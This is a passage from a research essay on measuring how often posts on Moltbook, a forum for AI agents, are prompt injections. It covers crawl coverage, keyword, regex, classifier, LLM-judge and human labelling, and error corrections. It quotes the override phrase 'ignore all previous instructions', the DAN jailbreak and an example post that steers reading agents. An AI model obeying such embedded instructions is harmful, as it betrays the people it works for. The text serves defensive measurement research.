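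| Injections among the missing posts | Rate for the whole period |
|---|---|
| None | 0.31% |
| 0.35%, as in the archive | 0.35% |
| 10% | 1.4% |
| 80% | 9.4% |

The missing posts would be only about 11% of the total. They could hardly lower a rate that is already so small, but they could make it 27 times higher. In general, if a collector captures a share *c* of all posts and finds a rate *r* among them, and the rate among the missed posts is *m*, then:

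true rate = *c* × *r* + (1 − *c*) × *m*

If nothing is known about *m*, the true rate can be anywhere between *cr* and *cr* + (1 − *c*). A researcher who wants to show that fewer than 1% of posts are injections, without assuming anything about the missing posts, must therefore capture more than 99% of all posts.

In *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, Ayan (2026) used another crawl to count 371,221 posts on 9 February, during the burst, and classed 356,484 of them (96%) as transactions. Nearly all such posts are short commands to create units of a cryptocurrency token. A program outside Moltbook reads them and credits the tokens to the account that posted them. They contain no instructions for the agents that read them, so they aren't injections by the definition used here. Even if all the other posts, fewer than 15,000, were injections missing from the archive, the rate in the table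 would be only about 0.8%.

Ayan's data also suggest that the archive is more complete than its authors think. If the archive held 371,085 posts from that day and these were under a tenth of the total, agents would have published more than 3.7 million posts in one day. Moltbook's counter showed only 2.36 million in total up to 29 March.

The archive is also too big to have come from the two-minute requests alone. It has 2.6 million posts, but those requests could have gathered at most about 2.45 million over the 78 days, given the limit of 36,000 a day and the fact that half the days in March and April were at or below 20,421. The collector most likely recovered older posts later, and the estimate of under 10% probably describes only what the regular requests would have caught. The API allows older posts to be recovered this way. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) describes requests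 that return up to 100 posts each, with a code for fetching the next, older batch.

Another crawl, by Zerhoudi and colleagues, does seem to have missed much of the burst. They report a peak of 148,897 posts a day, on 11 and 12 February. If that was their highest daily count, their crawl has at most 40% of the posts from 9 February.

Comments are much harder to collect. The Observatory's archive contains at least one comment for only 23.8% of the posts listed as having any. It holds at most about 8.5% of all comments, since it had 1.2 million by mid-April and Moltbook's counter had already reached 14.3 million by 29 March.

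The API returns at most 100 comments per request, and crawlers differ in how well they get past that limit. According to *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026), 0.49% of posts have 100 comments or more, but those posts hold about 62% of all comments. A crawler that stops at 100, like the one Price and colleagues used, therefore misses comments from the busiest threads, where an attacker would probably find the most readers.

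### Launch weeks, deleted posts and private channels

Many studies of Moltbook cover only its first days or weeks, when the site was changing fast. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) reports about 400 posts on 29 January and 7,400 the next day, when the site became widely known. A rate measured in that period mainly describes what newcomers posted.

The mix of posts also changed, which alone can change the injection rate. Token transactions made up 62.8% of the posts Ayan collected over two months and 96% on the busiest day, but by March agents were publishing about as many ordinary posts as transactions. If attackers posted 100 injections every day, the rate would be 0.03% on 9 February and 0.5% on a day with 20,000 posts. Over the two months, leaving out the transactions would make the rate 2.7 times higher, provided that none of them contained injections. Researchers should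 report the rate both with and without transactions.

In a long study, coverage can also change over time. The crawler used for *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* captured essentially all posts in the launch weeks but only about 85% of new ones from June 2026. If injections were more common among the posts it missed, the measured injection rate would fall in June even if attackers had changed nothing.

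Deletion biases a sample towards whatever moderators leave alone. Suppose agents publish 10,000 posts, including 100 injections, and within a day moderators remove 80 of the injections and 5% of everything else. A crawler that arrives a day later finds 20 injections among 9,425 posts, a rate of 0.2% instead of 1%. If the moderators became faster, the later crawl would show a lower rate even if the number of attacks stayed the same. Agents that visited in the first few hours would still have read the deleted posts.

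The available data only hint at how much removed posts matter on Moltbook. Price and colleagues requested the comments on 18,553 posts that were supposed to have some, and 1,006 of them, about 5%, returned none. The researchers couldn't tell whether those posts had been deleted or the requests had failed. Zerhoudi and colleagues recorded whether each post was marked as deleted or as spam, and 10.0% were marked as spam. The Observatory's collector normally records a post within minutes, so it probably catches many posts before anyone removes them. But if it recovered the posts of 9 February later, that day's data would lack anything deleted in the meantime.

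Researchers can't collect some of the text that agents read. The Observatory collects no private messages, and an attacker may prefer them because no other agent will see the attempt and warn the target. Agents inside companies read emails, support tickets and internal documents that no outsider can sample. There is no good reason to assume that Moltbook's rate applies inside companies, since an attacker who emails a company's invoice-processing agent has different aims from a spammer on a public forum. A crawl of posts also misses agents that read Moltbook but never post. Their absence doesn't affect the count of attempts, but they can still follow injected instructions.

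### A better sample

On a site like Moltbook, the easiest improvement is to stop relying on the newest 50 posts. Ayan reports a limit of roughly 100 requests a minute, and each request can return 100 posts. At that rate, a crawler that pages back through older posts could list all 371,221 posts from the busiest day in under 40 minutes. Researchers could then sample only for slower jobs, such as collecting whole comment threads, rechecking posts for deletion and having people label them.

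Those jobs should start at random times. Many agents run on fixed timers, and so do spammers' scripts, so a collector that always starts on the hour could catch the same accounts every time and always miss others. If the researcher picks minutes at random and takes every post published in each one, all posts have the same chance of selection. But a sample of 1% of minutes has a 99% chance of missing a burst that lasts one minute. The full list of posts shows which minutes were busy, so the researcher can sample those more heavily and give their posts less weight in the final rate.

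Communities need similar treatment. In Ayan's data, the largest community, general, has 63% of all posts, and two communities devoted to token transactions have another 19%. A simple random sample of 1,000 posts would include only about 180 from the thousands of other communities. The researcher could instead draw 500 posts from general, 500 from the two token communities and 500 from all the others. Suppose these samples contain two injections from general, none from the token communities and 15 from the others. The unweighted rate is 17 out of 1,500, or 1.1%. Weighting each group's rate by its share of all posts gives 0.63 × 0.4% + 0.19 × 0% + 0.18 × 3%, or about 0.8%. The separate rates also show where injections are most common.

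Account age is another sensible way to divide the sample. On 9 February, 73,750 agents published their first post, and Price and colleagues found that half the accounts whose activity they could time were active for less than two and a half minutes. An attacker who expects a ban has good reason to use new accounts. Sampling young and old accounts separately would show whether injections come mostly from throwaways or from established accounts, including hijacked ones.

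To estimate what agents read, a researcher needs a sample weighted by views. Moltbook's owner could draw one from the server's logs, much as Facebook samples views of posts. Votes are a poor substitute because an agent can read a post without voting, and because Price and colleagues found votes extremely concentrated, with a Gini coefficient of 0.992 on a scale where 0 means equal shares and 1 means that one account has everything. Outsiders can get closer by copying the agents' routine. At random times, a program could make the requests specified in Moltbook's heartbeat file, such as those for the newest posts and the top of the "hot" list, and save the results. Each saved item would count as one reading by an agent that follows the default instructions. The program contains no language model, so an injection can't hijack it. It would not represent agents whose owners have changed the routine,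 and it would need its own posts to attract the replies that an established agent reads.

The researcher should also revisit each sampled post, perhaps after an hour, a day and a week, and keep every version, because an author can edit out an injection after agents have read it. The Observatory's export keeps only the most recent record of each post. With all the versions, a study can report how many injections agents published, how many were still there a day later and how long a typical one stayed up. Linked pages need the same return visits, and the researcher should load them as several kinds of visitor to catch cloaking, where a site shows different content to different visitors.

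Only the operator can draw a sample from private messages or company systems. A company could select random items from its agents' logs, have its own staff label them, and publish the prompt injection rate and the number of items checked without releasing any of the text.

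## How can a post be labelled as an injection?

Researchers can label posts as injections using keyword lists, regular expressions, trained classifiers, language models as judges, or people, listed here from cheapest to most expensive. Large studies usually combine these methods, using a cheap one to pick out candidates and a more expensive one to check them. The check can improve precision by removing false positives, but it can't improve recall, because injections that the first method missed are never checked.

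### Keyword lists

A keyword scanner searches a post for listed phrases, such as "ignore all previous instructions", and reports any it finds. It misses injections that use other words. For example, it would miss the houseplant post that asks its readers to name a fish, because nothing in the wording is suspicious. It also flags posts that only quote an attack and, if carelessly programmed, posts unrelated to attacks.

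The best-documented example is *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Keane, 2026), a project by a master's student at the National College of Ireland. Keane scanned Moltbook posts and comments for phrases in seven categories, such as instructions to take on a new identity. The reported injection rate was 18.85% in the first collection of 47,735 items and 10.07% after Keane enlarged it to 137,014. Keane attributes the fall to one account, moltshellbroker, that was unusually active during the first collection.

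The paper reports an injection rate of 18.85% for the first collection, but its count of 4,209 injections out of 47,735 gives 8.8%. The percentage is probably the mistake, because the paper's other percentages are calculated from 4,209. If so, the rate rose slightly as the collection grew, rather than falling.

The figures for the account moltshellbroker don't fit either. Keane counted 1,137 injections from it in the first collection, but its reported 3.1% share of the 13,799 injections in the enlarged collection is only about 428. An account's total can't shrink when a collection grows. The seven categories also add up to 4,290 instead of 4,209, possibly because some items belong to two categories.

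In *The Substring Trap*, an interactive web page, Keane later explained that a programming error had inflated the result of a scan in which 56 keywords matched 9.87% of 207,391 items. The scanner looked for each keyword anywhere in the text, even inside other words. One keyword was "DAN", short for "do anything now", a well-known prompt that tells a chatbot to play a character without rules. The scanner found those letters 7,706 times, almost always in words such as "redundant", "dance" and "dangerous". After Keane changed the code to match only whole words, and to match some keywords only in capitals, the same keywords matched 1.48% of the items.

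The first paper probably has the same fault. It reports 1,877 hits for "DAN" and concludes that identity replacement is the most common form of attack, with 2,742 injections. If most of those hits came from words like "dance", that conclusion is unreliable too. Keane also used the method to compare Moltbook with other sites for agents, so that comparison may be wrong for the same reason.

The correction does not account for the whole drop in the rate. A fall from 9.87% to 1.48% means about 17,400 fewer flagged items, but the page lists only 10,176 false positives. Adding these to the roughly 3,070 items that still match gives an original rate of 6.4%, not 9.87%. Either the list is incomplete or the 9.87% came from a different count.

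A narrower set of high-confidence phrases matched 0.083% of the items, or about 170. Keane treats 1.48% and 0.083% as upper and lower bounds on the true rate, but it could be above 1.48% if many injections contain none of the keywords, or below 0.083% if most of the 170 items only quote attacks. Estimating the true rate would take a hand-labelled sample, which Keane acknowledges nobody has made. The first paper mentions a manual review of 500 items but doesn't report how many of the scanner's labels were right.

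### Regular expressions

A regular expression is a pattern that can match many wordings. For example, one could match "ignore" followed within a few words by "instructions". Like a keyword list, a regular expression takes the text of a post and returns the matches. Keane's correction used one to check that no letter came directly before or after a keyword.

Gautam and colleagues used 11 regular expressions to label 9,247 posts from 1,746 accounts in their Moltbook archive as injections. Some patterns match phrases like "AI agents reading this", and others match markers that imitate the labels in a model's input. The patterns also cover "POST /api" and "curl -X", which are parts of commands for sending requests to a server. Agents use such commands to post on Moltbook, so a post that helps a newcomer with the site's API could match.

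Gautam and colleagues state that they have not formally evaluated the precision or recall of these patterns. Every match in their count of duplicate posts is correct by definition, because they define a duplicate as a post with the same author and title as another. No text pattern can define an injection in this way, because some posts only quote attacks. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) also used pattern matching to search for attacks, in the first nine days of the same archive. Similar results from the two studies would only weakly confirm each other, because both could miss the same posts.

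Researchers can reduce false alarms by requiring a second sign before they label a post as an injection. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* searched Moltbook for claims about events such as court rulings and security breaches. Its early keyword lists flagged too many philosophical posts, so it switched to more specific words and also required each post to name a known organisation or link to an outside page. An injection scanner could similarly require both an override phrase and a command to do something. It would flag fewer essays about prompt injection but miss more attacks.

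### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier is a model, usually small, that has learned from examples of attacks and harmless text. It scores each text, and the researcher flags everything above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more injections but also flags more harmless text. To compare classifiers fairly, researchers often set each one's threshold so that it wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts, then measure how many injections it catches. Even at that setting, the measured injection rate on a site with no injections would be 1%.

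*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested 15 classifiers on three sets of examples. One set, BIPIA, has attacks inserted into emails, tables and answers to programming questions. The others, AgentDojo and τ-bench, contain the output of simulated tools, such as a calendar or a shop's product database. The table gives the share of injections that five of the classifiers caught at the 1% setting.

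| Classifier | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |

A good score on one set is therefore weak evidence of a good score on another. PIGuard did well on BIPIA because its developers had trained it on 1,116 examples from BIPIA. Horizon-Labs did best on both agent sets. Liu found no text from either set in Horizon-Labs' training data, but that data did include other injections inside documents and tool output.

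Training a detector on the kind of text that surrounds an attack seems to matter more than training it on the attack itself. PIGuard's training data contained 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu inserted into τ-bench, but only as short prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs with those attacks and 55.8% of the outputs with the nine that were not in its training data.

False alarms also depended on the kind of text. At its normal setting, the classifier ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages, but 30.1% of the harmless tool output in AgentDojo and 66.9% in τ-bench. Another classifier, PIGuard, gave its maximum score to a tool's message that a password had been updated.

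A detector can also flag instructions meant for people as injections. In *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026), Meta's Prompt-Guard-86M caught 90% of attacks but also flagged 69% of harmless texts, which included documentation and how-to guides. Moltbook has a lot of similar material. Roughly a quarter of the popular posts that 10a Labs grouped by topic for *When Agents Talk* were about how agents work and how to build them.

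Most classifiers in Liu's study were also poor at spotting requests for something harmless but unrelated to the agent's job. The best classifier other than PIGuard caught 39% of these requests in BIPIA. The houseplant post is an injection of this kind, so a classifier would probably miss it. None of Liu's sets contains Moltbook posts, and the scores vary too much to assume that any of them would hold on Moltbook.

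### Language models as judges

A language model can also act as a judge that takes the post and written labelling instructions and returns a label, often with a reason. It can use the whole post as context, which helps it distinguish a quoted attack from a real one. It costs more per post than a small classifier, and its labels depend on the wording of its instructions. An injection in the post can also hijack the judge, because the post is part of the judge's input.

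*WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 detectors, six of them for text, on attacks against agents that browse the web. One text detector prompts a model to repeat a secret word and ignore the text that follows. If the model fails to repeat the word, it has presumably followed instructions in the text, so the detector labels the text as an injection. This detector caught none of the 991 malicious texts.

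The best single text detector was PromptArmor, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check whether a text contains malicious instructions. It caught 28% of the malicious texts and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the harmless ones. It caught 46% of the 601 malicious texts that contain an explicit instruction and none of the other 390, which steer an agent without telling it what to do. Some of those 390 would fall outside the definition of injection used here.

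The examples most relevant to Moltbook are 84 malicious forum comments and software bug reports. PromptArmor caught 61% of them (margin of error about 50% to 71%). Prompt Guard 2, which caught 69% of AgentDojo's attacks in the other study, caught none of the 84. When the researchers rewrote these attacks without explicit instructions, PromptArmor's detection rate roughly halved.

Newer models catch more injections, but they still flag many harmless pages. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 18,350 web pages, half of which contained an injection. Based on the scores for the pages' HTML code, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra caught about 97% of the injections and wrongly flagged 14% of the harmless pages, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 caught only about 80% but wrongly flagged 4%. Another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.1, refused to judge more than a quarter of the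 pages. On HTML, counting its refusals as flags raises its false-positive rate from 6.5% to 23.6%, so a study should state how it counts refusals.

These detection rates may be too high for injections in general, because models also chose the injections in the benchmark. Chen and colleagues began with about 1.09 million distinct pages flagged by a browsing agent's classifier or by regular expressions. Three models judged each page twice, and the researchers kept the 5.3% of pages that received at least four of the six votes. An injection that these models failed to recognise could not enter the benchmark, even if it would have fooled an agent.

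Chen and colleagues also trained a small classifier on part of their collection. It beat every large model on overall accuracy and wrongly flagged only 1.35% of harmless pages in HTML form. Given PIGuard's results outside BIPIA, the classifier would need a separate test before anyone used it on Moltbook.

10a Labs used a language model to classify 228,684 Moltbook posts. The model first separated harmful posts from benign ones, then labelled most of the harmful ones toxic, manipulative or malicious. Experts who reviewed about 400 posts disagreed with the model most often about the manipulative label. That label covers 29,449 posts, about 70% of those counted as harmful, so the headline figure of 18.28% harmful posts depends mainly on the least reliable label.

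A security expert also reviewed the posts that the model had labelled malicious, which made up 1.48% of the total. The match with Keane's corrected rate is a coincidence, since 10a Labs' malicious class includes scams and malware, while Keane counted keyword matches. The experts used their review to improve the model's instructions, so the same 400 posts can't fairly test the final version.

Several judges can be better than one. *INFUSE* (2026) compared judges' answers with the labels of three people, who read records of agents at work and, without seeing those answers, labelled whether each agent had obeyed an injection. A single small model, GPT-4o-mini, missed 40% of the cases that people counted as obedience, while a committee of judges missed about 5%. The comparison is a useful example for Moltbook studies, although recognising an injection in a post is a different task from deciding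 whether an agent obeyed one.

### Human review

Human review is the slowest and most expensive way to label posts, and researchers test the other methods against human labels. In a large collection, reviewers can check only the posts that a cheaper method has flagged.

Google searched a public web archive for prompt injections in three stages. It first looked for common attack phrases, but most of the results were security articles and other harmless material. It then used its Gemini model to classify each suspicious passage as part of the page's story or out of place, and people reviewed the results. Google's account omits the number of pages that passed each stage, so outsiders can't calculate the search's precision.

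Khodayari and colleagues published much more detail. They collected attack phrases from earlier research and public reports, then substituted alternative wordings until they had 3,963. These produced 27,860 matches in their Common Crawl pages. For each match, their software saved the surrounding 1,000 characters and the position on the page, and it grouped the matches for which these were the same. The review had six steps:

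1. Accept every match in an HTTP header, which is technical information that a server sends along with a page.
2. Read a random sample of 1,000 groups to find common harmless types, such as tutorials and code examples.
3. Copy the labels from that sample to matches with the same surrounding code, address parameters and page topic.
4. Sort the undecided matches by site and topic, and open representative pages in a browser.
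5. Give priority to suspicious signs, such as near-invisible text or the phrase "if you are an LLM".
6. Review every remaining match individually.

The researchers confirmed 12,075 of the 27,860 matches (43%) as injections. They accepted at least 5,408 of these without reading them individually because they were in headers, where the researchers reasoned that an attack phrase is very unlikely to have an ordinary purpose. trackr.live's *Half the Validated Prompt Injections Rode in HTTP Headers* describes this reasoning as plausible but notes that test pages and copied settings could be exceptions.

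Without the header matches, the share of matches confirmed falls to about 30%. This figure is more relevant to a forum, where a post has only a title and a body. Precision can be even lower. On GitHub, Nakibly and Babo kept only seven of their 123 matches.

Two reviewers split the matches between them. To check consistency, they cross-checked 200 random entries from each half and discussed disagreements until they reached a consensus. They don't report how often they disagreed at first, so it is hard to tell how much the total of 12,075 would have differed with other reviewers.

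### Labels that change

Malware researchers have worked with unreliable labels for years. Many use VirusTotal, a website that runs a file through dozens of antivirus programs and lists their verdicts. Users make the final decision themselves, and they commonly call a file malicious if some minimum number of programs flag it.

*Maat* (2020) reports that researchers have no standard way to turn VirusTotal's results into a label, and that labels based on a fixed minimum number of flags can change when the set of antivirus programs changes. Suppose a researcher labels an app malicious if at least ten programs flag it, and exactly ten do. If VirusTotal removes one of those ten, the app is labelled harmless after the next scan, even though the app is the same. *Towards Accurate Labeling of Android Apps for Reliable Malware Detection* (2020) studied these changes and found that such rules can still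 work well if researchers choose them carefully.

The four-of-six vote in *BrowseSafe++* is a rule of the same kind. If a company updates or withdraws one of the three models, a second run could keep different pages. Researchers who use language models as judges should record the exact model versions, the instructions and the date. When they relabel a collection, they should keep the old labels so that readers can tell a change on the platform from a change in the judge.

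In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) list inaccurate and unstable labels among common pitfalls. They also warn about label shift, a change over time in how common each class is. If injections on a forum become half as common, a classifier that still catches the same share of them and wrongly flags the same share of harmless posts will have lower precision. A classifier's precision in Moltbook's launch week would therefore be a poor guide to its precision in later months.

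### A labelling protocol

Neither Keane's rates nor the one from the Moltbook Observatory Archive come with a published sample that two people labelled independently. Labelling 1,000 posts would take each person only about 17 hours, at one minute per post.

Labelling starts with a codebook, a written set of rules with examples. It could begin with the working definition given earlier and add difficult cases, such as a quoted attack or the invitation to join a church by running a command. *Automated Annotation with Generative AI Requires Validation* (2023) recommends that at least two experts and the language model use the same codebook. The coders can improve the rules on a set of practice posts, but should then stop changing them and measure accuracy on posts they did not use to improve the rules.

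Two people should then label every post separately, without seeing each other's labels or the scanner's. A reviewer who knows that the scanner has flagged a post may be more inclined to call it an injection, so the sample should mix flagged and unflagged posts in random order. The unflagged posts are also needed to find injections the scanner misses. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) used a similar method to check an automated system's labels. Three researchers labelled the topic and emotion of 200 Moltbook posts without seeing the system's answers.

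The researchers should report how often the coders agreed before any discussion. Simple percentages are misleading when injections are rare. Suppose two coders label 1,000 posts, each marks ten as injections, and only five of those are the same posts. They agree on 990 posts, or 99%, but on only half of the posts that each of them marked. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

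κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If both coders marked 1% of posts at random, they would agree on 0.01² + 0.99², or 98.02%, of them. Kappa is therefore (0.99 − 0.9802) / (1 − 0.9802), or about 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Coders who used a codebook to label agents' behaviour for *INFUSE* reached a kappa of 0.85.

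Kappa can also understate how well coders agree when nearly all the answers fall into one class. In *What Do AI Agents Talk About?*, it was low for some questions for this reason, even though the coders gave the same answer for 76% to 96% of items. Along with kappa, researchers should therefore publish how many posts both coders marked, how many only one marked, and how many neither marked.

Coders also need an "unclear" label for posts they can't classify using the codebook. When Zerhoudi and colleagues searched Moltbook for leaked passwords and access keys, they marked some types of match "not determinable" because the surrounding text didn't show whether the secrets were real. If a sample of 1,000 posts has eight clear injections and six unclear ones, researchers can report an injection rate of 0.8% to 1.4%. They should keep these unclear cases separate from disagreements that arise because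 one coder overlooked a rule.

Finally, the researchers should publish the posts with both coders' original labels, the final labels and the scanner's mistakes. They can usually leave out account names, since a false positive would link an innocent account to an attack. Keane set a good precedent by releasing the faulty scanner's output next to the corrected version, so anyone can see which words caused the false alarms and check whether the totals add up.

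## How does a count of flagged posts become an estimated rate?

Most injection rates start as a count of posts flagged by software. To turn the count into an estimate, researchers have to subtract the false alarms and add the injections the software missed. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is, and they worked out much of the arithmetic decades ago.

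### Why most flags are wrong when injections are rare

Suppose 100 out of 100,000 posts are prompt injections, a true rate of 0.1%. Suppose also that a scanner flags 90% of the injections (its recall) and 1% of the harmless posts (its false-positive rate).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injections | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless posts | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| All posts | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

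Only 90 of the 1,089 flagged posts are injections, a precision of about 8%. Counting every flag as an injection would give a rate of 1.09%, almost 11 times the true rate.

Lowering the false-positive rate would improve precision much more than raising recall would. Cutting the rate to 0.1% would raise precision to 47%, while a scanner that caught all 100 injections would still have a precision of only 9%. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) make the same point about Pinterest in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. A language model there labels a sample of viewed content every day, and they write its instructions to keep false positives as low as possible while holding recall above a minimum.

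False alarms also hide real changes. If the number of injections doubled to 200, the scanner would flag 1,178 posts instead of 1,089, a rise of only 8%. The same rise could occur if the scanner flagged 89 more harmless posts that quote an attack.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Rogan and Gladen published a correction for these errors in the *American Journal of Epidemiology* in 1978. It uses the medical terms sensitivity, which is the same as recall, and specificity, which is the share of harmless posts that the scanner leaves unflagged (99% in the example). Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it from the two sources of flags, real injections and false alarms:

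observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

observed rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1), or 0.00089 / 0.89, which is 0.1%.

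The correction works here because the example gives the exact error rates. When the observed rate is close to the false-positive rate, subtracting one from the other leaves a small number at the top of the fraction, so a slight error in either rate can make the result very inaccurate. If the researcher put the false-positive rate at 0.9% instead of 1%, the corrected rate would be 0.21%, twice the true one. At 1.1%, it would be slightly below zero, which is impossible. Measuring a false-positive rate of 1% to within a tenth of a percentage point takes about 38,000 harmless posts, or more than 600 hours of labelling at one minute each.

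Medical studies have had this problem with much smaller validation samples. Edwards and colleagues use data from a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. In a separate validation study, the test had given one false positive among 32 people without HIV. The correction lowers the estimate to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so a 95% interval would run from below zero to almost 10%. About four fifths of the variance comes from the specificity, which was estimated from those 32 people.

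In a more famous case from April 2020, researchers tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for coronavirus antibodies. Fifty tested positive, or 1.5%, and after adjusting for differences between the sample and the county, the researchers reported a rate of 2.5% to 4.2%. Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, reanalysed the unadjusted count. The test had wrongly come back positive for two of 401 samples known to be negative. Its false-positive rate was therefore probably about 0.5%, but it could have been 1.5%, which would account for all 50 positives. Gelman and Carpenter's Bayesian model includes this uncertainty and cannot produce a negative rate. It gave a 95% interval of 0% to 1.8%. Similarly, a researcher who tested a scanner on 401 harmless Moltbook posts, saw two false alarms and then flagged 1.5% of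 the site could not rule out that every flag was a false alarm.

Even without validation data, the share of posts flagged sets an upper limit on the false-positive rate. If a scanner flags 1.48% of a collection, it wrongly flags at most 1.48% of the harmless posts, as long as it is at least as likely to flag an injection as a harmless post. *Analysis of the specificity of a COVID-19 antigen test* applied this reasoning to mass testing in Slovakia, treating every positive result as false and looking for the county that gave the lowest limit. Researchers could do the same with Moltbook's communities, but the lowest limit would hold for the whole site only if false positives were equally common everywhere, and a community that discusses security will have more of them.

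The correction magnifies errors when recall is low, because it divides by a small number. The best text detector in *WAInjectBench* caught 28% of malicious texts and flagged 0.1% of harmless ones, so the correction would divide by about 0.28, multiplying any error in the observed rate by 3.6. If the scanner flags nothing, the correction cannot produce a useful estimate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports a case in which a language model checking the work of transaction-handling agents flagged no defects in a whole batch. A scanner that cannot recognise the kind of injection on a site will flag no injections of that kind, however many there are.

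Both *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply the correction to language models used as judges, with error rates estimated from a set of human labels. Estimating those error rates once and reusing them can produce wrong results. When Fiedler (2026) did this in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* to compare two models' answers to biology questions, one comparison ranked the worse model first with high confidence.

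The same thing could happen in a comparison of two forums. Suppose 1% of posts on forum A and 0.5% on forum B are injections. A scanner has 80% recall on both, but wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless posts on A and 1.5% on B, where agents often quote attacks. It flags 1.3% of A's posts and 1.9% of B's. If the researcher corrects both figures with the error rates measured on A, the estimates are 1% for A and 1.75% for B. B then appears to have a much higher injection rate than A, although its true rate is half of A's.

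### Checking flagged and unflagged posts

Researchers can avoid borrowed error rates by having people check posts from the collection itself, in two stages. In the example below, the collection has 207,391 items, as in *The Substring Trap*, and the scanner flags 1.48% of them. The results of the checks are invented.

In the first stage, people read all the roughly 3,070 flagged posts and find that half are injections. These 1,535 injections are 0.74% of the collection. In the second stage, they read 1,000 posts drawn at random from the 204,321 the scanner didn't flag, and find no injections.

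Even if a random sample of 1,000 unflagged posts contains no injections, there may be some among the rest. If a share *r* of the unflagged posts were injections, the chance of finding none in the sample would be (1 − *r*)¹⁰⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when *r* is about 0.3%, so 0.3% is the 95% upper bound on *r*. When a sample contains no injections, dividing three by the number of posts checked gives approximately the same bound.

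| Group | Posts | Posts checked | Injections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3,070 | 3,070 | 1,535 |
| Unflagged | 204,321 | 1,000 | 0 to 613 |
| Whole collection | 207,391 | 4,070 | 1,535 to 2,148 |

The rate for the whole collection is therefore between 0.74% and 1.04%. The scanner's recall could be anything from 71% to 100%.

If the researchers had stopped after the first stage, they would have had only the 0.74%, which is a lower bound. Any study that reviews only what its software flagged also produces a lower bound. Examples are the 12,075 web injections that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed and the seven GitHub matches that Nakibly and Babo kept. The true figure for the searched text is at least as high as the reported one, assuming the reviewers made no mistakes.

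Each unflagged post in the sample represents about 204 posts in the collection. If one of the 1,000 had been an injection, the estimate would have risen by 204 injections to 0.84%, with a 95% interval of about 0.74% to 1.29%. A reader who wrongly marks one harmless post as an injection raises the estimate by the same amount, so a second person should check every post marked as an injection in this group.

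More labelling would narrow the range, and it should go to the unflagged posts. Checking only 300 of the flagged posts instead of all 3,070 would add less than 0.1 percentage points of uncertainty either way. The labour saved could go towards checking 6,000 unflagged posts. If none of those were injections, missed injections could add only 0.05 percentage points to the estimated rate.

Dobi and colleagues use a more flexible version of this method. A model gives each item a risk score, and items with higher scores or more views are more likely to be sampled. The estimate then weights each item to correct for these unequal chances. Low-scoring items can still be selected, so the sample can include violations that the model doesn't recognise. At Pinterest, using the scores made violating items six to 11 times more common in the sample, which gave a more precise estimate for the same number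 of labels. But in a simulation, relying too heavily on the scores made the interval 2.9 times wider, because a few low-scoring items then had very large weights.

### When posts are copies of each other

The formulas so far treat each checked post as a separate piece of evidence. Twenty copies of one template from one account are closer to a single piece. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

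design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Here *m* is the number of posts from each account, and *ρ* (rho) is the correlation between the labels of two posts from the same account. *ρ* is 0 if knowing one post's label doesn't help predict the other's, and 1 if every account posts either only injections or none. Dividing the number of posts by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent posts that would be equally informative.

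Suppose a researcher picks 50 accounts at random, labels 20 posts from each, and finds that 10% of the 1,000 posts are injections. If *ρ* is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5, or 10.5, and the sample gives about as much information as 95 independent posts. The 95% interval is therefore about 4% to 16%, rather than the 8% to 12% that the usual formula would give for 1,000 independent posts.

Clustering can weaken a finding of zero even more. If the 1,000 clean unflagged posts in the earlier example had come from 50 accounts and been clustered in the same way, the upper bound would be about 3% instead of 0.3%, and the scanner could have missed more than 6,000 injections.

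Accounts rarely post equally often, so *m* should be the average number of posts in the account that a randomly chosen post comes from. Busy accounts raise this average because they contribute more of the posts. In the feed described earlier, one spammer posted 200 copies and 400 other accounts posted twice each. The average account has about 2.5 posts, but a randomly chosen post comes from an account with 41.6 posts on average. Since *ρ* is 1 in this feed, the design effect is also about 42, and the 1,000 posts provide only as much information as about 24 independent posts.

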